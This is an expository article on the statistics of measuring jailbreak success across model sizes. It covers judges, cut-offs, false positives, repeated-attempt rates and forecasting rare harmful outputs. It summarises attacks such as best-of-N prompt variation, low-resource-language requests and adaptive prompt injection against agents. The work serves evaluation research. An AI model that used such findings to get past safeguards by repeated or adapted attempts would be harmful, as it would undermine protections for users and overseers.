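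The compliance probability of a reasoning model is thus an average over the chains it might write. If half of the chains lead to refusal and half to compliance, the probability is 50%, even though each chain determines the answer. The sampled rate is still linear in this probability. But greedy decoding follows a single chain, and small differences in wording can decide the result. Yamaguchi and colleagues started a DeepSeek model's reasoning with one of two sentences that meant nearly the same thing. The average compliance score over 15 runs was 0.98 with one and 0.00 with the other. A reasoning model's greedy result may therefore flip from one model size to another because the wording of the chain changed, while the average compliance probability barely moved.

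*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports another abrupt change in reasoning models that perform poorly on safety tests. An internal signal of refusal stays high through most of the reasoning, then drops in the last few tokens before the answer. This drop happens within a single response, so it doesn't imply a sudden change from one model size to the next.

### Willingness and competence

A jailbreak can fail even when the model doesn't refuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry group that develops benchmarks, notes that some responses sound cooperative but are too vague to use, while others open with a refusal but then help. It therefore treats refusal as an intermediate signal rather than the final verdict.

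Definitions of a successful jailbreak differ. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range from "non-refusal", which counts even a wrong answer as a success, to "operational", which requires a correct and complete one. Its own judge uses the operational definition, so a response counts as a success only if it is relevant, factually correct, sufficiently complete and, where the order of steps matters, correctly ordered.

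With a judge of this kind, the probability of a successful jailbreak on a given prompt is a product:

P(success) = P(complies) × P(correct | complies).

We can call the two factors *willingness* and *competence*. If a correct answer needs k steps, and the model gets each one right independently with probability q, competence is q^k. This is the p^L formula again, with steps in place of tokens.

Suppose the publisher's judge counts a jailbreak as successful only if the assistant reconstructs the lighthouse murder in five correct steps. Willingness falls across the five models as before, while accuracy per step improves.

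| Model | Willingness | Accuracy per step | Competence (five steps) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 95% | 0.30 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 73% | 0.60 | 8% | 6% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.90 | 59% | 16% |
| 4 | 5% | 0.97 | 86% | 4% |
| 5 (largest) | 0.7% | 0.99 | 95% | 0.6% |

The smallest and largest models have similarly low success rates for opposite reasons. Model 1 almost always attempts the requested task but is almost never capable of completing it, while model 5 is capable but almost never makes an attempt. Someone who saw only the success rates of the first three models might conclude that safety gets worse with size, although each larger model is less likely to attempt the task.

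Rising competence can also produce a jump by itself. If willingness were 50% in all five models, their success rates would be 0.1%, 4%, 30%, 43% and 48%. The jump between models 2 and 3 would look like a sudden failure of refusal training, although the models refuse equally often. This part of the mirage critique applies most directly to jailbreak results. A small model's low ASR is also a poor basis for forecasts, because it may reflect low competence.

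Researchers can separate willingness from competence by labelling each response for both refusal and correctness. To calculate the success rate, they have to multiply the two factors for each prompt and then average the results. Suppose a model always complies with one request that it cannot answer, and always refuses another that it could. Its average willingness and average competence are both 50%, so multiplying the averages gives a success rate of 25%, but the model never gives a successful answer.

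Another precaution is to check how a model behaves before an attack. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, count an attack as successful only if the model had refused the same request in its plain form. Otherwise, they argue, a failure might come from an inability to recognise and refuse harmful requests rather than a lack of robustness. That ability varied widely. The smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested (0.5 billion parameters) refused about 56% of the plain harmful requests, and the largest (14 billion) refused about 98%.

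This filter prevents requests that a model would have answered anyway from inflating its ASR. But it also means that each model is tested on a different set of prompts. The small model is tested only on those it had already refused, which are probably the ones it refuses most firmly, while the large model is tested on nearly the whole set. The small model's filtered ASR may therefore look too low compared with the large model's. The filter also doesn't test whether a model could give a correct harmful answer, so competence still has to be measured separately.

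## How the judge and its cut-off change the rate

A model's willingness and competence affect its published rate only through the labels a judge gives its responses. A judge that makes more mistakes on one model size than on another can therefore create a difference between their rates.

### Phrases, classifiers and rubrics

The simplest judges check responses for refusal phrases. Studies that measure jailbreaks this way count any response without such a phrase as a success, even if it is nonsense.

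A trained classifier learns from examples labelled by people or other models. It often gives a probability that a response is harmful, and testers count the response as harmful if that probability exceeds a cut-off, commonly 0.5. Two such classifiers are Granite Guardian and the one supplied with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing models.

Testers can also give a general language model written grading instructions, called a rubric. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a rubric that asks whether the response refuses (r = 1 if it does, 0 if not), how specific it is (s, from 1 to 5) and how convincing it is (c, from 1 to 5). The StrongREJECT score is

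(1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8.

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales. An answer with the highest rating on both scales scores 1. The score thus reflects both willingness and competence, but a convincing answer may score highly even if it is wrong, such as when the publisher's assistant confidently names the wrong murderer.

Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 responses and compared the median ratings, rescaled to 0–1, with the output of several automatic judges. Phrase matching overstated success by 0.48 on average, while the rubric and the HarmBench classifier each overstated it by 0.01. Phrase matching also tended to rank the 17 jailbreak methods in the wrong order (its correlation with the human ranking was −0.39, against 0.85 for the rubric). The rubric's average error was 0.08 over all responses but 0.20 over those that people had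 scored above zero, so it was less accurate on the responses that matter most for a success rate.

### Where the cut-off falls

Averaging StrongREJECT scores preserves the differences between weak and strong answers. But many testers want a success rate, so they count a response as a jailbreak if its score is above 0.5. A response rated 3 for both specificity and convincingness scores exactly 0.5 and doesn't count. If the judge raises either rating to 4, the score becomes 0.625 and the response counts. Of the 25 possible pairs of ratings, five give exactly 0.5, so the choice between "above 0.5" and "at least 0.5" can also change the rate.

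Suppose the publisher of detective novels tests four sizes of its assistant, none of which refuses. At each size, 80% of responses get the same score, 10% score 0.125 lower and 10% score 0.125 higher.

| Model | Average score | Success rate, cut-off above 0.5 | Success rate, cut-off above 0.625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 0.375 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.500 | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.625 | 90% | 10% |
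| 4 (largest) | 0.750 | 100% | 90% |

The average score rises by 0.125 at every step, but the success rate jumps by 80 percentage points between models 2 and 3 with one cut-off, and between models 3 and 4 with the other. The cut-off that Schaeffer and colleagues applied to reconstructed images also made a gradual change look sudden.

The jump is this steep only because responses from the same model get similar scores. If every response scored either 0 or 1, both cut-offs would give the same success rate, equal to the average score. A cut-off therefore distorts a curve more when more responses score close to it.

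### Eight attacks and three judges

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. They measured success separately with a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and the language model Qwen3-30B, which scored responses using the StrongREJECT instructions. Scores above a cut-off of 0.5 from Qwen3-30B counted as successes.

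The judges' results differed most for attacks that used low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. These attacks succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under phrase matching, 94 (62.7%) under the classifier and 4 (2.7%) under the rubric. They ranked first of the eight attack methods under phrase matching and the classifier, and last under the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, which gives no help but contains no refusal phrase.

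No judge was consistently the strictest. For a method based on fictional stories, the classifier found no successes in 150 cases, while the rubric found 56 (37.3%). A fixed correction therefore can't convert one judge's attack success rate into another's.

The choice of judge also changed how the models compared. Under phrase matching, a method that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded on 98% of requests with Vicuna and 100% with Qwen3, so the two models looked about equally vulnerable. Under the rubric, the rates were 64% and 4%. These models belong to different families, so the gap isn't evidence about the effect of size, but the choice of judge could hide or reveal a gap between two model sizes in the same way.

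The cut-off had little effect in this study. Across all 27 combinations of model and method, counting unmodified requests as a ninth method, the average rubric score was within about 5 percentage points of the success rate, so most scores must have been close to 0 or 1. The judges disagreed mainly because they counted different things as success and because they made errors.

The study covers only three small models and 50 requests, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the full experiment to measure variation between runs. Nobody checked how accurate Qwen3-30B is as a judge in this setting, and some of the attacks also used it to write or select prompts.

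The judges also didn't always label the same response when an attack produced several. Phrase matching counted a success if any response lacked a refusal phrase, the classifier labelled one response that a separate scorer had picked, and the rubric used the highest score. These selection rules may explain part of the 93-point gap. The translated requests in Vicuna's responses still show that much of the phrase-matching figure was wrong.

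### How a judge's errors enter the rate

Suppose a share p of responses really are successful jailbreaks under some agreed definition. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of these that it labels as successes, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of all other responses that it wrongly labels as successes. On average,

observed rate = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p).

If both error rates stay the same from model to model, the observed rate is a straight-line function of p. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, a 10-point change in p becomes an observed change of 8.8 points. Constant error rates shrink differences slightly, but they can't turn a smooth change in p into a jump on a percentage axis.

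They do more damage near zero, because the observed rate can't fall below the false-positive rate. With the same judge, true and observed rates compare as follows:

| True rate (p) | Log-odds of p | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.2 | 10.8% |
| 1% | −4.6 | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | −6.9 | 2.1% |
| 0.01% | −9.2 | 2.0% |

If the rows are successive model sizes, the risk falls tenfold at each step, but the observed rate levels off at about 2%. If the sizes run in the opposite order, the risk grows tenfold at each step, but the observed rate barely changes at first and then rises sharply. Converting the observed rates to log-odds doesn't help, because they already include the false positives.

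Testers who know both error rates can correct the observed rate:

p = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

The correction works well for high rates but badly for low ones. An observed rate of 2.1% implies a true rate of about 0.1% if the judge's false-positive rate is 2%, but about 0.7% if it is 1.5%. Few tests have enough human labels to distinguish a false-positive rate of 2% from one of 1.5%.

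If the judge's error rates differ between models, safety can appear to depend on model size when it doesn't. Suppose the publisher's assistant gives away the ending in 5% of responses at every size, but the small models ramble and the judge often mistakes rambling for an answer. If the judge's sensitivity is 90% at every size, and its false-positive rate is 15% on the small models and 1% on the large ones, the observed rates are 19% and 5%. If the rambling stops at a certain size, the measured ASR drops abruptly there, although the assistant is no safer.

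A judge can cause this problem even if its overall accuracy is the same for every model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. On one system, the judge counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes, so the observed rate is 46%. On the other, it counts 90% and 30%, so the observed rate is 60%. The paper also cites earlier research in which judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

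### What human audits found

Researchers estimate these error rates by comparing a judge's labels with human ones, and the results vary widely. *DoubtProbe* (2026) sampled 50 responses from each type of attack and found that GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human experts 98.3% of the time. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that GPT-4o matched the human label on only 103 of 132 responses (78%), but its sample deliberately included many responses on which automatic judges disagreed. The human raters had set aside another 108 responses as ambiguous or only partly compliant, so those had no clear label for a judge to match.

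*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges on 596 responses that people had labelled. A trained classifier caught 97% of the harmful responses, and 84% of the responses it flagged were harmful. For three general language models, 81% to 94% of the flagged responses were harmful, but the models caught only 6% to 65% of all harmful responses. A model could therefore look very safe just because its developer chose the judge that missed 94% of successful jailbreaks.

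*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much larger audit, with 6,642 human labels for responses from four models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. People labelled only responses that a small classifier trained on StrongREJECT scores had flagged as harmful. They found 1,437 harmful, so only 22% of the flags were right (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

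Changing the cut-off didn't solve the problem. For responses from Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge's scores for harmful and harmless responses overlapped too much for any cut-off to separate them. The probability that it scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

The sample makes these judges look less accurate than they would in ordinary use, because it leaves out the plain refusals that the first classifier had labelled correctly. The audit is still evidence that a judge's errors vary with the model being judged. On responses to unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B. Averaged over judges and attacks, responses from the smaller models were slightly harder to label. With only four models from three families, this is weak evidence that model size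 affects judge accuracy.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) used both Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier to test a statistical model of repeated jailbreak attempts. On the same 12 million responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Granite flagged 4.4% as unsafe and HarmBench flagged 0.3%. Biroli then hand-labelled 500 responses from a second run of 4 million without seeing the judges' verdicts, excluded 37 as unclear, and weighted the sample to represent the whole run. By these labels, 14% of the responses Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those HarmBench flagged.

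Granite caught 85% of the harmful responses that at least one judge flagged, while HarmBench caught only 30%. Both judges also missed 3 harmful responses among the 96 clearly labelled ones that both had passed. If that share held across all 3.8 million responses that both passed, about 119,000 of them would be harmful, compared with about 29,000 of the flagged responses. The true rate would then be 3.7%, close to Granite's 4.4%, so a judge's overall rate can be about right even when most of its flags are wrong, as Granite's were. The 3.7% estimate is rough, because it depends on three responses and the confidence interval for their share runs from 1% to 9%.

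The audit also found a floor like the one in the formula. Of the 97 labelled responses to the 20 hardest-to-jailbreak requests that Granite alone had flagged, 2 were harmful. Granite flagged about 1.4% of all responses to these requests, and nearly all of those flags were false. More testing with the same judge would measure its false-positive rate more precisely but reveal little about the model.

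Biroli also tested the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, and which of the two sizes had the higher jailbreak rate depended on the judge. Based on the fitted averages, an attempt on a typical request succeeded about 4.6% of the time with the smaller model and 1.2% with the larger one under Granite, compared with about 0.15% and 0.23% under HarmBench. Biroli set the strength of the attack separately for each model, so neither pair of figures isolates the effect of size. But both judges labelled the same responses, so the reversal must come from the judges.

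### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish an attack success rate (ASR) from the quantity it is meant to estimate. This is the probability that an attack succeeds, given a definition of success, a population of harmful requests, and circumstances such as what the attacker knows and how many attempts are allowed. They argue that two ASRs can be compared if they meet two conditions.

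One condition is *conceptual coherence*, which means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Comparing an ASR from a single attempt with one from hundreds of attempts is a mistake even if both figures are accurate, much like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

The other is *measurement validity*, which means that each ASR accurately measures the probability it is meant to measure. The requests, as well as the judge, can make an ASR inaccurate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier benchmark had classed as violating OpenAI's policy on political activities. They found that complying would clearly violate the policy for one request, would be borderline for seven and would not violate it for two. If a larger model is better at recognising that such requests are harmless, it will answer more of them,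 and its ASR will rise without any added danger.

Comparisons within a model family can meet the first condition fairly easily, since one laboratory can use the same definition of success, requests, decoding settings and number of attempts for every size. Using the same judge for every size doesn't guarantee the second condition. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model tested, which jailbreak studies rarely do. Human labels would be most useful for the models just before and just after a suspected jump.

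### Safe partial answers

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. The "safe completions" that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give are one example. Replacing refusals this way can sharply lower the refusal rate without making the model more dangerous.

Suppose the publisher's old assistant refuses 150 of 200 questions about endings and gives away 30 endings. The publisher retrains it to discuss a novel's themes and setting without revealing the culprit, and 120 of the refusals become safe answers. The refusal rate falls from 75% to 15%, while the share of responses that give away an ending stays at 15%. An ASR that counts every response without a refusal phrase rises from 25% to 85%. If the publisher introduced the new training with its third model size, refusal would seem to drop suddenly at that size.

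OpenAI's experiments are consistent with such a shift. Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. On malicious prompts, the two were about equally safe, but the safe-completion model's safe responses scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on average. The scale runs from 1 to 4, where a bare refusal scores 1 and a concrete safe alternative scores 3. In a separate comparison on prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model.

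Yuan and colleagues don't report refusal rates, so we don't know how far they fell, if at all. Many bare refusals probably became explanations, alternatives or partial answers, since the rise in helpfulness would otherwise be hard to explain. A judge that follows the StrongREJECT rubric may still count some of these responses as refusals, because the rubric treats a response with no specific helpful information as a refusal.

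A yes-or-no safety label can also miss changes in how serious the failures are. On prompts about biological risks, Yuan and colleagues rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The two models differ in more than their safety training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the training's effect. But a judge that counts every policy violation would show a smaller improvement than one with its cut-off at moderate harm.

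Partial answers may also make rubric scores more sensitive to the cut-off. Nguyen and colleagues found mostly extreme scores on older and smaller models, but a safe partial answer could plausibly get middling ratings. If the publisher's judge rates such an answer 3 for both specificity and convincingness, the jailbreak counts as a failure. One more detail about the setting could raise the specificity rating to 4, and the response would then count as a success even though it still doesn't name the murderer.

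## Repeated attempts and small test sets

A judge labels one response at a time, but a user can repeat a request. ASR@N accounts for this by counting a request as a success if at least one of N attempts works. ASR@N rises with N for any model that sometimes complies, so the number of attempts affects the size at which a model family starts to look safe.

### One prompt, many attempts

Suppose each attempt on a prompt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one success is therefore

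ASR@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The term (1 − p)^N has the same form as the exact-match score p^L, because a prompt counts as safe only if all N responses are safe.

The table shows the formula's results for the five sizes of the publisher's assistant. The assistant's log-odds of revealing the lighthouse murderer fall by 2 from each size to the next. Any complying response counts as a success.

| Model | 1 attempt | 25 attempts | 500 attempts |
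|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 95% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 2 | 73% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 3 | 27% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 4 | 5% | about 70% | about 100% |
| 5 (largest) | 0.7% | about 16% | about 97% |

With one attempt, the largest fall is 46 percentage points, between models 2 and 3. With 25 attempts, the first three models look equally unsafe, and the largest fall is about 54 points, between models 4 and 5. With 500 attempts, even model 5 almost always reveals the murderer. The models are the same in all three columns, so the apparent safety gain moves to larger models only because the testers make more attempts.

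ASR@N reaches 50% when the per-attempt success rate p is about 0.69/N. A tenfold increase in N therefore lowers the log-odds of p at that point by about 2.3, slightly more than the change from one model size to the next in this example. Extra attempts also make the curve a little steeper, but far less than greedy decoding does.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same probability of success. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that this excludes attackers who revise their prompts after each failure.

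Such attackers can succeed much more often than the formula predicts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven AI agents on 1,024 tasks with prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the content an agent reads. Prompt injections differ from ordinary jailbreaks but raise the same measurement problem. A single fixed injection succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the attacker could adapt the injection over up to 64 attempts, success rates were between 31% and 95%.

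The attack success rate against Kimi K2 rose from 0.59% on one fixed attempt to 95% over 64 adaptive attempts. At the original rate, 64 independent attempts would have succeeded on at most 32% of tasks. Sonnet 5 started higher, at 2.05%, but reached only 31%, the lowest of the seven agents. A low rate on one fixed attempt was therefore a poor predictor of how well an agent would resist an adaptive attacker.

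### From one prompt to a test set

For a whole test set, ASR@N is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over the prompts, each with its own p. We call 1 − ASR@N the *surviving share*, meaning the share of prompts on which every attempt has failed.

For a single prompt, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, N. But researchers who tested whole sets of prompts found that the share of prompts for which every attempt had failed often fell much more slowly, roughly as a power law N^(−b). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true.

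Suppose the publisher has a very large set of questions, with the assistant's compliance probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of questions surviving N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N, which is then 1/(N + 1). This share is 10% after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999, which is close to a power law with b = 1. A single question with a 10% compliance probability would have only a 0.003% chance of surviving 99 attempts.

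The average failure rate falls slowly because of the hardest prompts, where each attempt has a very small probability p of succeeding. After N attempts, most prompts with p well above 1/N have had at least one success, and the rest mostly have p below about 1/N. The share of prompts with no success therefore depends on how many have very small p.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the surviving share follows a power law with exponent b if the density of prompts near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). They also prove the converse under mild assumptions. When b is less than 1, the density rises as p approaches zero, so there are many very hard prompts and the surviving share falls slowly with extra attempts.

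They checked this account on existing jailbreak data for 159 requests from HarmBench. For each request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all requests, this chance followed a power law for most models but fell faster than any power law for Llama 3 8B. The attack had succeeded on every request for that model within the permitted number of attempts, so the data contained no group of extremely hard requests to slow the average's decline.

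### Forecasting many attempts from few

Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate ASR@N from a sample. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a figure that is too low on average. Kazdan and colleagues describe a standard unbiased estimate, which is the share of all possible groups of N attempts from the sample that contain at least one success. If 2 of 100 attempts on a prompt succeeded, the unbiased estimate of ASR@25 is 44%, while the formula gives 40%. But this method needs at least N attempts on every prompt, so estimating ASR@10,000 takes at least 10,000 attempts per prompt.

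Schaeffer and colleagues used data from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), in which Hughes, Price and colleagues sent models up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of the 159 requests. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, without alterations, succeeded on 0.6% of requests. Using altered versions succeeded on 41% of requests after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000.

These rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Sending GPT-4o 500 altered versions of each request gave an attack success rate of 56%, 22 times the rate from sending the original request 500 times. The successful prompts were unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues sent them again, only about 20% of the new responses were harmful.

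"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" fitted the formula −log(ASR) = aN^(−b) to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the ASR after 10,000. For text prompts, the predictions missed by 4.4 percentage points on average, and they were consistently too low for models with a high final ASR. Errors by the automatic judge also created a false plateau in the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. The search on a request could stop early because the judge had wrongly flagged a response. If human reviewers then rejected the flag, the request counted as a failure, even though the remaining attempts had not been made.

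Kazdan and colleagues give several reasons why fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes forecasts badly. The estimates for different values of N come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The curve's slope may also change beyond the values of N used to fit the line. Suppose the surviving share is 0.9/N + 0.1/N^0.2. It is 15% at N = 10 and 4.9% at N = 100, and a straight line through those points predicts 0.5% at N = 10,000. The true value is 1.6%, because the second term shrinks more slowly and eventually makes up nearly all of the total.

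They instead estimate how p varies between prompts and calculate ASR@N from that. They assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose the curve that best fits the number of successes on each prompt. This lets them treat a prompt with no successes as evidence of a low p without assuming that p is zero. They also spend more attempts on the hardest prompts, which matter most when N is large. With a total of 10,000 samples across all prompts, they predicted the results of taking 10,000 samples per prompt more accurately than earlier methods did.

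Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the same distribution. If n is the number of attempts that the testers have made on each request, their preferred forecast is

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α,

where α describes how many requests have a success probability near zero. For example, if ASR@100 is 80% and α is 0.4, the forecast for ASR@1000 is 92%. If α is 0.1, there are more very hard requests and the forecast is only 84%. Feng and colleagues remark at one point that a small α means rapid growth in risk, but their formula implies the opposite.

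The tests covered GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, with three attacks and two judges, on the 159 HarmBench requests. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the ASR@N formula, had an average error of 12.04 points. It treats any request with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible to jailbreak. In one case the actual ASR@1000 was 92.6%. The first method predicted 89.4%, and the simpler one predicted 77.2%.

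These forecasts are good, but they cover only the same model and requests, at up to ten times the number of attempts observed. They don't predict how a larger model would respond.

Changing the number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. On GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that one attack had a lower ASR than another after a single attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. The same can happen with two model sizes. Suppose a small model has a 1% chance of complying with any request on each attempt, while a large one always complies with 2% of requests and never with the rest. The small model looks safer after one attempt, with an ASR of 1% against 2%. After 100 attempts, its ASR is 63% and the large model's is still 2%.

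### Power law or exponential

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong attack can change the form of the curve. They sampled responses to harmful requests with and without added text designed to defeat the model's safeguards. Without the added text, the surviving share followed a power law. With it, they found

surviving share ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN),

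where C, ν and μ are constants. The last factor is exponential, so it eventually dominates, however small μ is.

In their explanation, the form of the curve depends on the safest prompts. If some prompts have a success probability arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law continues. If the attack raises the success probability of even the safest prompts above some minimum, the surviving share must eventually fall exponentially. The curve for Llama-3.2-3B became exponential under attack, while the curve for a stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law. Halder and colleagues conclude that the curve's form depends on the attack's strength relative to the model's safety training.

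Biroli disputes both the power law and the reason for the exponential fall. In Biroli's *barrier model*, each request b has a baseline barrier α_b, and each random variation a of the request has an additional barrier η. At temperature T, the probability of an unsafe response is

p = e^(−α_b − η/T),

with a maximum of 1. Averaging over the variations gives each request a single success rate, and the model implies that the logarithms of these rates roughly follow a normal distribution. Extremely low rates are then too rare to sustain a power law with a fixed exponent. In Biroli's data, the local exponent (the steepness of the curve on logarithmic axes) rose from 0.1 at 2 attempts to above 2 at several hundred.

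The model predicted well over a longer range than Feng and colleagues had tested. Biroli fitted it to 100 variations of each request and used it to predict the surviving share for up to 10,000 variations. Its typical error was a factor of about 1.2 for both Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Feng and colleagues' method was off by a factor of about 1.7 for Qwen2.5-3B and about 2 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Biroli attributes the exponential fall to the limited number of requests in the test set. The surviving share for 400 requests is an average of 400 exponentials. Once N is large enough, only the hardest request matters, and the average becomes

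(1 − p_min)^N / 400,

where p_min is the success rate on that request. This is a pure exponential, and it takes over once N exceeds about 1/p_min. To test the explanation, Biroli drew random subsets of different sizes from the 400 requests. The exponential fall began later in larger subsets, as it should if the size of the test set causes it.

The judge probably contributed as well. With Granite Guardian as the judge, the expected crossover for Qwen2.5-3B was at about 100 attempts. Granite's false-positive rate on the hardest requests was about 1.4%, or about one in every 70 attempts, so false positives alone could have produced a crossover near that point. At that rate, a perfectly safe model would have an ASR@100 of 76%. With the stricter HarmBench classifier, the barrier model puts the crossover at about 20,000 attempts, beyond the range of the experiment.

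In both accounts, an exponential fall appears whenever the lowest success rate is above zero. They differ on whether that minimum comes from the attack or from the small number of requests. Biroli's experiments used random variations, and the barrier model doesn't cover attacks that improve a prompt step by step, so neither refutes Halder and colleagues' result for stronger attacks. Repeating the subset test with those attacks would help settle the matter. If the crossover moved as the test set grew, the finite set would be responsible; otherwise, the attack would be the better explanation.

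Under either explanation, an exponent fitted on one range of N can be misleading when used to compare model sizes on another. In Biroli's model, a wider spread of success rates between requests makes a language model look worse after a few attempts, because more requests are easy, but better after many, because more requests are extremely hard.

### What zero successes can rule out

A small test can also create a jump because it can show zero successes at several different true success rates. If the true rate is p, the probability that 100 independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^100. Setting that probability to 5% gives p = 2.95%, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3%. For n attempts without a success, the bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

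A 3% upper bound on the success rate per attempt still allows a high risk over repeated attempts. If every attempt succeeds with probability 2.95%, another 100 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A test with zero successes in 100 attempts therefore can't exclude an ASR@100 of 95%.

Model 5 in the lighthouse example complies 0.7% of the time. Fifty attempts would all fail about 71% of the time, so its reported rate would usually be 0%. A model that complies a tenth as often would usually get the same result.

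The effect looks most like emergence when risk grows with size. Suppose testers make 50 attempts on each of four models:

| Model | True success rate | Expected successes in 50 | Chance of no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 0.01% | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 4 (largest) | 10% | 5 | 0.5% |

The most likely result is three zeros followed by a rate of about 10%. On a chart, the risk would seem to appear suddenly in the largest model, although the true rate rose tenfold at every step. Plotting the log-odds doesn't help, because the log-odds of an observed rate of zero are minus infinity.

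Error bars should show this uncertainty, but the most common kind fails when the observed rate is zero. The usual formula for the standard error of a rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of attempts. If p is zero, the error bar has no width and suggests complete certainty. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this formula for large samples. For tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends other intervals. One of these, the Wilson interval, runs from 0% to 3.7% when none of 100 attempts succeeds. It is slightly wider than the 3% bound because it also allows for errors in the other direction.

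In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. A model tends to do well or badly on related questions together, so 100 related questions carry less information than 100 unrelated ones. Even a version of the interval that corrects for this was unreliable when there was little data.

How testers divide their attempts also matters. Sampling 100 responses to the lighthouse question bounds the risk for that question alone. Sampling one response to each of 100 questions bounds the average risk for questions of that kind, but it can easily miss a single question that the assistant answers half the time. Neither design can show that a larger model has reached zero risk.

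### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Deployed models answer far more queries than any test contains. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk of a large deployment from a small test, even if that test produced no harmful responses. They record the probability that each query produces the harmful behaviour, which they call its *elicitation probability*. Queries with probabilities of 0.1% and 0.0001% will both usually get safe responses, but the first is much more informative about what might happen at scale.

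The probability that at least one of n different queries produces harm is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n).

This is the ASR@N formula with a different probability for each attempt. The result can be close to 1 even if each query has a low probability of success.

Jones and colleagues predict the highest probability in a larger set of queries from how the highest values grow within the test. They define Q(n) so that only one query in n has a probability above it. They found that −log Q(n) tends to fall as a power law in n, as extreme value theory (the statistics of maximums) predicts for many distributions. They fit this curve to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend it to the larger set.

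Suppose the publisher tests 1,000 ways of asking for the murderer's name. One in 100 has a compliance probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Between these two points, −ln Q falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in n, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 2%.

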